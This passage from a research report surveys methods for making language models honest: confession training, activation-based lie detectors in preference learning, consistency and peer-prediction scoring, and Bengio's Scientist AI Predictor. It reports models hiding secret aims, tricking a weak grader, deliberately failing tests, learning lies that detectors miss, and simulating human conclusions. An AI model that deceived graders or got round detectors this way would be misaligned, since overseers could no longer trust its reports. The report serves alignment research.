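Wang and colleagues hoped to do better with an "honest-only" format. They used a special marker in the question to tell the model to answer inside a separate block of text, where training rewarded only honesty. Even if other training had taught the model to please its graders, it would have had no pressure to do so inside the block. The reasoning that some models write before they answer is a precedent, since it sometimes includes plans that they leave out of the answer.

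The format did not beat general honesty training. Models still lied inside the block about the same information they lied about elsewhere, and training them to be honest inside it also made their ordinary answers more honest. The researchers tried to separate the block from ordinary answers more sharply by giving it a strange, formal style and by training the ordinary assistant to lie on the same questions, but neither helped. The best results came from training the assistant to be honest in general and adding the honest-only prompt afterwards.

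These experiments don't rule the idea out, but they show that an "honest" label alone does not stop habits learned elsewhere from carrying over.

### What the model has to be lying about

One of the Anthropic researchers later concluded that this kind of training works only on examples where the model would otherwise have lied. Teaching a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest, because it would have said so anyway.

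Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1, once with the model giving the correct answer and once with it giving a false one. In both versions, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The training therefore taught the model to give false answers as well as to admit them.

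Afterwards, the researchers gave the model long tasks with an aim they told it to keep secret, such as booking flights only on American Airlines although they cost far more. They then questioned the model and scored its answers using F1, which is 1 if the answers reveal every secret aim and never report one that doesn't exist. The original model scored 0 and the trained model 0.98. The trained model was just as likely as the original to carry out the secret aim.

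Li and colleagues then removed the part of the training that taught the model to give false answers. The conversations still contained false answers, but the model learned only to admit to them. It could already do this almost perfectly, and training on it hardly made the model more honest elsewhere. Questioning no longer revealed any details of the secret aims. Part of the benefit returned when the researchers added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the false answers more like ones the model would produce itself. They suggest that learning to give false answers had made the model less willing to admit to them, so the honesty training had something to correct. Training on false answers alone reduced the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%.

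To train a model to report its own beliefs, developers need examples where they know it would lie, but the lies that matter most are about things the developers don't know.

### Matching the belief or the facts

Li and colleagues also tested whether admissions should match the model's belief or the facts. They chose difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief.

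Suppose the model believes a treaty dates from 1648, but the correct year is 1659. After it answers "1648", training on the facts teaches it to say "No, my answer was false", while training on its belief teaches it to say "Yes, my answer was true". Training on the facts removed most of the improvement in honesty about secret aims. Training on the belief restored much of it, even though the model was learning to say that wrong answers were true.

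The result supports the distinction between honesty and truthfulness. It also means accurate labels can damage honesty training on questions where the model is mistaken, because they teach the model to say things it doesn't believe. Developers can avoid this by using only questions whose answers the model clearly knows, as long as they can still find or create lies about those questions.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about graders. First, the secret aims were written in the prompt. A habit of pleasing graders would come from training, and the model might not be able to describe it. Second, the model was less obedient after training. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its openness may have come from ignoring the instruction to keep quiet, although the researchers doubt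 this was the main cause.

### Honesty or thoroughness?

OpenAI researchers have trained models to write "confessions", reports on whether an answer followed the rules and instructions. An AI judge rewards the report for accuracy, separately from the reward for the answer. After training, models were somewhat more likely to mention misbehaviour such as deliberately failing a test.

Better reports don't necessarily mean that the model has become more honest. The OpenAI model was already good at confessing before any training, and researchers who examined its errors found no deliberate omissions before or after. Its missed confessions came from confusion or ambiguity. Training may instead have taught it useful habits, such as checking its work more carefully or listing more possible faults.

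OpenAI's researchers accept that this may be part of the explanation, but they don't rule out an improvement in honesty. In one of their experiments, a model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number of words. As it learned the trick, it confessed to it more often. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the increase that training caused. A better test would start with a model that lies in its confessions and check whether confession training stops it.

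Confession training helps because it separates the reward for admitting a fault from the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the model's reward. But the judge that grades the confessions also makes predictable errors.

### Lie detectors in the labelling process

Wang and colleagues suggest that an honest version of a model could help grade the original, but they did not test whether their methods would still work under training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this question for a lie detector that reads a model's activations.

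The detector selects which answers get an expensive expert check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 9 honest answers. Experts then review 99 answers instead of 1,000. The ordinary graders judge the rest, including the 10 lies the detector missed.

Cundy and Gleave built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with facts for the assistant, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one, the facts include an incident in which an app showed unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained the detector on 5% of the conversations, with correct labels. In training the model, they used the detector only to help label the other conversations. Simulated graders rated a lie higher than the truth if the detector missed it, and much lower if the detector caught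 it.

This does not remove the reason to lie. In the experiment, a missed lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie is worth:

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

If the detector catches 70% of lies, the expected reward for a lie is −0.1, so telling the truth looks like the better choice. But a detector's misses can be as predictable as a grader's errors, and a model can earn 2 for any kind of lie the detector regularly misses.

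Honesty improved under some conditions and not under others. It depended on three things:

- **The detector's accuracy.** When the detector caught well over 80% of lies, models lied in less than a quarter of their answers. When it caught fewer than about 70%, models that learned by reinforcement lied in more than 85%.
- **How much the model explored.** Models that learned only from the fixed pairs of answers lied much less than models that wrote their own answers during training and received a reward for each.
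- **The penalty for drifting from the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty reduced lying from as much as 95% of answers to about 25%. The starting model was mostly honest, so staying close to it preserved honesty.

Based on these results, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that developers use only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, prefer training on fixed answers, and keep a substantial penalty for drift. The paper adds that they should keep a separate monitoring method out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

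The experiment used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one dataset and simulated graders. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the same conditions would be enough for larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models may need fewer examples to learn which lies earn a reward. Developers who train advanced reasoning models also tend to use weaker penalties for drift. Developers can measure whether a detector catches 90% of lies only where someone knows which answers are lies.

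### Consistency without labels

Beliefs should be consistent. A model that believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon should reject the claim that it is not. ARC considered penalties for inconsistent answers in its report. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed using consistency instead of labels to find out what a language model represents as true.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, gives the model each statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then looks for a pattern in the model's activations that assigns a probability p to the "yes" version being right and q to the "no" version, and makes this penalty as small as possible:

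(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the easy solution of assigning 50% to everything. For the statement that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, four patterns would score as follows.

| What the pattern tracks | p | q | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| The popular misconception | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
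| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with whatever comes last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

The method rejects patterns that track nothing or agree with everything, but it can't distinguish the facts from the misconception, because someone who holds the misconception is as consistent as someone who doesn't. A human simulator would therefore pass by consistently giving the answers of a person who is wrong.

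Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a prompt describes a character with an opinion, the method can detect whether a statement agrees with that character instead of whether it is true (recounted in Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*).

Newer methods look for consistency across many answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes *internal coherence maximization*, which starts with the model's own labels for a set of questions and resolves any contradictions. In the version for large datasets, a program divides the questions into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and has it relabel that one. After many rounds, the remaining labels are those the model can predict from the others. Developers can then train the model on these labels.

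*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several such methods have performed as well as training on correct labels. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours. It argues that a model trained on a huge amount of text is the best practical guide to which behaviours belong together, because it closely approximates the source of its data.

The same property can preserve shared errors. Suppose the questions concern ten popular misconceptions. One set of labels follows an encyclopedia, and another follows what most people say. Both sets are free of contradictions, and a model that has read human writing could predict any label in either set from the other nine, so coherence alone doesn't determine which set is selected.

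Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when something other than truth is more prominent in the data. They asked models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems, and added a character to the prompt who agreed with one solution at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. It fell by less than 5 points in most cases when they added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. The models seem to have represented the character's opinion more strongly than any other feature.

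Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This included methods trained on correct labels for an easy task, such as comparing two numbers. Adding those easy labels to a consistency method, or combining many patterns in the hope that one would match the truth, helped only sometimes. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics, although the value judgments had no correct answer.

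Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the resulting labels, which is how internal coherence maximization would normally train a model. Their most worrying point, which also applies to fine-tuning, is that developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels, so they would see no sign that a method had found a political leaning or a popular opinion instead of the truth.

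### Scoring answers against other answers

*Peer prediction* rewards an answer for the information it gives about other answers. It comes from economics, where researchers use it to encourage honest reports from people whose answers nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Several models answer the same question. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is:

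log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before)

Suppose the expert gives a 20% probability to the target answer and raises it to 60% after reading a participant's explanation. That participant earns log 3, or about 1.10 using natural logarithms. If the explanation were misleading and lowered the probability to 10%, the participant would lose about 0.69. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

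Knowing more can also help a participant predict other people's mistakes. For example, someone who solves a tricky problem often knows where others will go wrong.

If all the models start with the same probabilities for how their answers relate, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect a higher reward by changing its own answers while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues proved that this remains approximately true when the models' starting probabilities differ, provided there are enough participants and experts from the same population. But other equilibria can give the same reward. For example, if every model stated the opposite of its answer to yes/no questions, and the expert took this into account, the answers would predict each other equally well.

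Shared errors cause trouble for a similar reason. Suppose graders have taught the other participants to say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The expert initially assigns that answer a probability of 50%. It raises this to 80% after reading a participant who agrees, and lowers it to 30% after reading one who says the wall is not visible. Agreeing therefore scores 0.47, while the honest answer scores -0.51. The graders' answer still scores best, even though other participants have replaced the grader.

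In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and told one of them to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it next on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than using the verdicts of an AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

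However, three of the four participants were honest. In separate tests with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when half the participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. Models that had all learned from the same graders would be a harder test, because they might all tell the same falsehoods.

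The scores also predict only weakly whether a particular answer is right. The table shows their correlation with correctness for several sizes of expert, alongside the correlation for an ordinary AI judge of the same size.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

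Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to have a low correlation with yes-or-no correctness, but that doesn't explain why larger experts gave negative correlations. They suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers to choose one, which brings back some of the need for reliable labels.

Across whole subjects, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore seems to work best where people can often check answers by other means, and worst where popular misconceptions are most common.

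## Predictors trained to separate facts from what people say

Consistency checks can't distinguish a fact from a popular misconception, partly because both appear in a model's training text as plain assertions. *Scientist AI* would change how the training text presents both. It is a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, describes the aim as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

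The core of the design is a *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05, which is the probability that it will rain, not the probability that those words appear in a text.

### Rewriting the training text

Before training, a program would rewrite every piece of text so that its form shows whether anyone has verified the content. Bengio has called this "truthification", and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls it *epistemic contextualization*.

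Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven theorems enter the data as plain statements. Everything else enters as a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. It is true that he wrote this, although the claim itself is false.

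The truth of a contested claim is a *latent variable*, a quantity the Predictor has to infer because it is never directly observed in the data. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the training procedure must include "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation. A second component, the *Explainer*, generates other possibilities, such as that the author wanted to sell something. The Predictor estimates how likely each possibility is and learns from how well they account for the record. Ordinary text contains few verified facts, so the Predictor would get little practice at judging plain statements if "X is true" were not always included.

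The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability of each statement given all the rewritten data. The calculation starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible causal account of the world before any data arrive and favours simpler accounts. The data then shift probability towards the accounts that predict them best.

After training, people can give the predictor "A website says X" to get a prediction about what websites say, or "X" alone to get an estimate of whether X is true.

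### A thousand websites and three measurements

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on this text would learn to repeat the claim. But if the training data attribute every claim to its source, the Predictor mainly learns from each new copy about the people who make the claim.

Suppose 1,000 websites claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The data also include three eye tests in which nobody could make out an object that looked as small as the wall would from there. The Predictor starts with a 50% probability that the wall is visible. Each test result is nine times as likely if the wall is not visible as if it is, so together the tests favour "not visible" by 9³ = 729 to 1.

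How much evidence the websites provide depends on why they agree. If they all copied one old book, they count as only one claim. If the book is 1.5 times as likely to make that claim when the wall is visible as when it isn't, the odds that the wall is visible are 1.5 to 729, a probability of about 0.2%.

If the Predictor instead treats each website as separate evidence, even very weak evidence adds up. Suppose each claim is only 1.01 times as likely if the wall is visible as if it isn't. A thousand such claims favour "visible" by about 21,000 to 1 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), which outweighs the tests and raises the probability that the wall is visible to about 97%.

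| Statement put to the Predictor | Explanation of the websites | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "A travel website says the wall is visible from the Moon." | Either | Close to 100% |
| "The wall is visible from the Moon." | They all copied one book | 0.2% |
| "The wall is visible from the Moon." | Each is slight independent evidence | 97% |

If the Predictor is unsure which explanation is right, it can average the answers they imply, weighted by how likely each explanation is. If it gives copying a 98% probability, its answer is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 97%, or about 2%. The sources and dates in the records could help it recognise copying, for example if every later website repeats the book's wording. The rewriting lets people ask the two questions separately, but the answer to the second is only as accurate as the Predictor's explanation of why people make the claim.

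### What the safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates the posterior and its answers don't depend on the effects they would have. This differs from the definition at the start of this report, which compares an answer with the model's belief. A Predictor that is honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense can still be wrong if the data are misleading or the prior is poor.

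Their main safeguard is *consequence invariance*. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, including a grader's approval. Developers also may not choose between versions of the Predictor by how accurate each one's forecasts proved after release, since this could favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

When a forecast might affect the event, people ask the Predictor what would happen if the system published a particular number. As in the earlier bank example, more than one forecast may prove accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the *Scaffold*, the software around the Predictor, must then choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to the least harm.

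Bengio and colleagues also prove a result about unwarranted confidence. If the tolerance is 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails when it reports more than 95% although the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% although the posterior is above 10%. Every such failure involves a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the report and the posterior. The proof assumes that, with enough training, gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. The result, that these failures also become vanishingly rare, follows almost directly from that assumption.

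Their central theorem concerns "dangerous" Predictors, which would raise the odds of a specified serious harm by more than an allowed amount even with a safety filter in place:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and nobody can calculate R or C directly.

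Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, the filter for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors would not be independent in a Predictor that had learned to give people's conclusions, because many would have the same cause. The theorem also provides little assurance of everyday honesty, since a Predictor could repeat the Great Wall myth without being dangerous in this sense.

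### Withholding without lying

Bengio makes the best-known claim about the design in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He treats the Predictor's answers as "true", "false" or "unknown". He says the Predictor may know something and not tell us, but when it confidently calls a statement true or false, "it does not lie". He adds that this holds only in the limit, as data and computing power increase.

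Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio would ask how probable the harm is. Whether the posterior lies between 90% and 95% is a definite mathematical fact, even if the event is uncertain. If the Predictor's error is at most 2 percentage points, any report between 92% and 93% establishes that the posterior is in that range. People could then treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. In the SmartVault, they would reject any plan unless the Predictor gave a high probability that the diamond would stay.

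The guarantee rules out unwarranted confidence, but it is weaker than "does not lie" suggests because it still allows a Predictor to report 50% when its internal calculations have already settled the question. If those calculations indicate that the diamond is gone, reporting 50% is misreporting, because 50% is itself a claim about how likely the theft is. Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor might have such hidden knowledge and note that this would not violate their condition.

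Bengio describes the worst case as a system that reports only what people would say can be deduced. That would be safe if people made only valid deductions. But people can reach a false conclusion by reasoning sensibly from a fake picture, as in the SmartVault example, and a Predictor that reported their conclusion would be confidently wrong. The guarantee rules out this error only if training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on such questions.

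### Who decides what counts as verified?

Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for rewriting the data but don't provide a finished method. By default, a record counts only as something someone said. Bengio would apply this default even to claims in scientific papers and use the factual form only for data known to be true.

LawZero's examples show that this rule is hard to apply. *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and the safety paper does the same with "The Earth orbits the Sun". Neither is a single measurement, the output of a computation or a mathematical proof. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, which is part of a grader's job.

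Labelling mistakes are serious because the posterior assigns a probability of 100% to every verified record. If a labeller who believes the Great Wall myth enters it as a verified fact, the training target for that statement becomes 100%, however many eye tests contradict it. If such errors follow a pattern, the Predictor could fit the data better by learning what labellers accept as verified than by learning what is true.

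Bengio and colleagues expect errors to be rare. They propose checks for suspicious records and greater caution where the data are doubtful. Bengio says that most deliberately planted falsehoods would enter the data only as claims, and that developers must secure data collection. The safety argument assumes that nobody has assembled the data to mislead the Predictor.

The labeller's task is at least easier than grading answers. A labeller can decide whether a record is a measurement without knowing whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and developers could set rules for whole types of source. But stricter rules leave fewer verified facts for the Predictor to learn what the factual form means.

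### Will training reach the intended probabilities?

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over everything that people can say about the world. Bengio and colleagues require a training penalty that is zero only at the posterior, but they don't fully specify how to construct one. Their accuracy results also assume that the prior includes a correct account of the world and that the data become informative enough to identify what matters. The results describe what happens with enough data and computing power, but not how much is enough.

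Even then, the guarantee is about the share of questions on which the Predictor is overconfident. A Predictor that is badly overconfident on only one question in 10,000 has an excellent average, but that question might be about a robbery that fools the cameras. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may remain after any finite amount of training, and recommend wide safety margins where mistakes would have serious consequences.

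### "It is so" or "people would conclude that it is so"

The Predictor might also learn the wrong meaning for the factual form. Given the statement "The diamond is in the vault", it could act as a human simulator and estimate whether a well-informed person would conclude that the diamond is there.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the facts explain the data better. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain laboratory reports, safety warnings and customer complaints in several languages. The Predictor also uses the same words for a fact and for a claim about it. A hidden second meaning would therefore make its account of the world longer, which would be justified only if it improved predictions. They call these points assumptions that need testing.

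The rewritten data rule out a Predictor that equates truth with what most people say, because it would get the factual records wrong wherever a measurement contradicted popular opinion. They don't rule out a Predictor that imitates a careful person who knows about the measurements, because that person would reach the right conclusion in those cases. Imitating a careful person differs from reporting the truth only where even careful people would be fooled, and nobody can supply a verified record for those cases.

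A shared belief can also explain many claims at once. A thousand websites repeat the Great Wall myth because their authors believe it, and a Predictor needs to represent that belief anyway to predict what they write. Krestnikov found that small models generally did not favour the truth over a consistent false rule, which is another reason for doubt. However, his training text did not identify its sources, so the experiment did not test LawZero's method.

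LawZero also replies that the Explainer makes the reasoning visible. If a Predictor relied on "a careful observer would see a diamond", that statement might appear among its explanations, where people could notice it. This helps only if the Predictor's knowledge can be put into words, and Bengio and colleagues concede that some of it might not be. They also concede that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

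When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He thinks the meanings of latent variables should not drift, but he can't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the Predictor's meanings match those of an ordinary language model. That could detect a bizarre private meaning, but it is a poor test for a human simulator, because an ordinary language model has also learned from what people say.

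### Critics and experiments

Independent critics have raised similar doubts. Some argue in online discussions that the design must still directly solve the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, doubts the method on practical and theoretical grounds and questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly answers that objection, because its Predictor estimates the effects of its own published answers.

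According to Wiblin, critics also worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but training such a model at the scale of the leading systems would cost billions.

The safety paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing each component at increasing scale.

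Bengio and colleagues propose giving a Predictor the same claim in factual and reported form, then checking whether its answers differ where they should and stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten data, which would be much cheaper than training a Predictor from scratch, although the finished design would not start from such a model. To detect a human simulator, the tests would need questions that the researchers know the answers to but that careful people with the Predictor's evidence would get wrong. Researchers could create these by withholding the decisive measurements from the people while leaving the Predictor enough other data to infer the answer.
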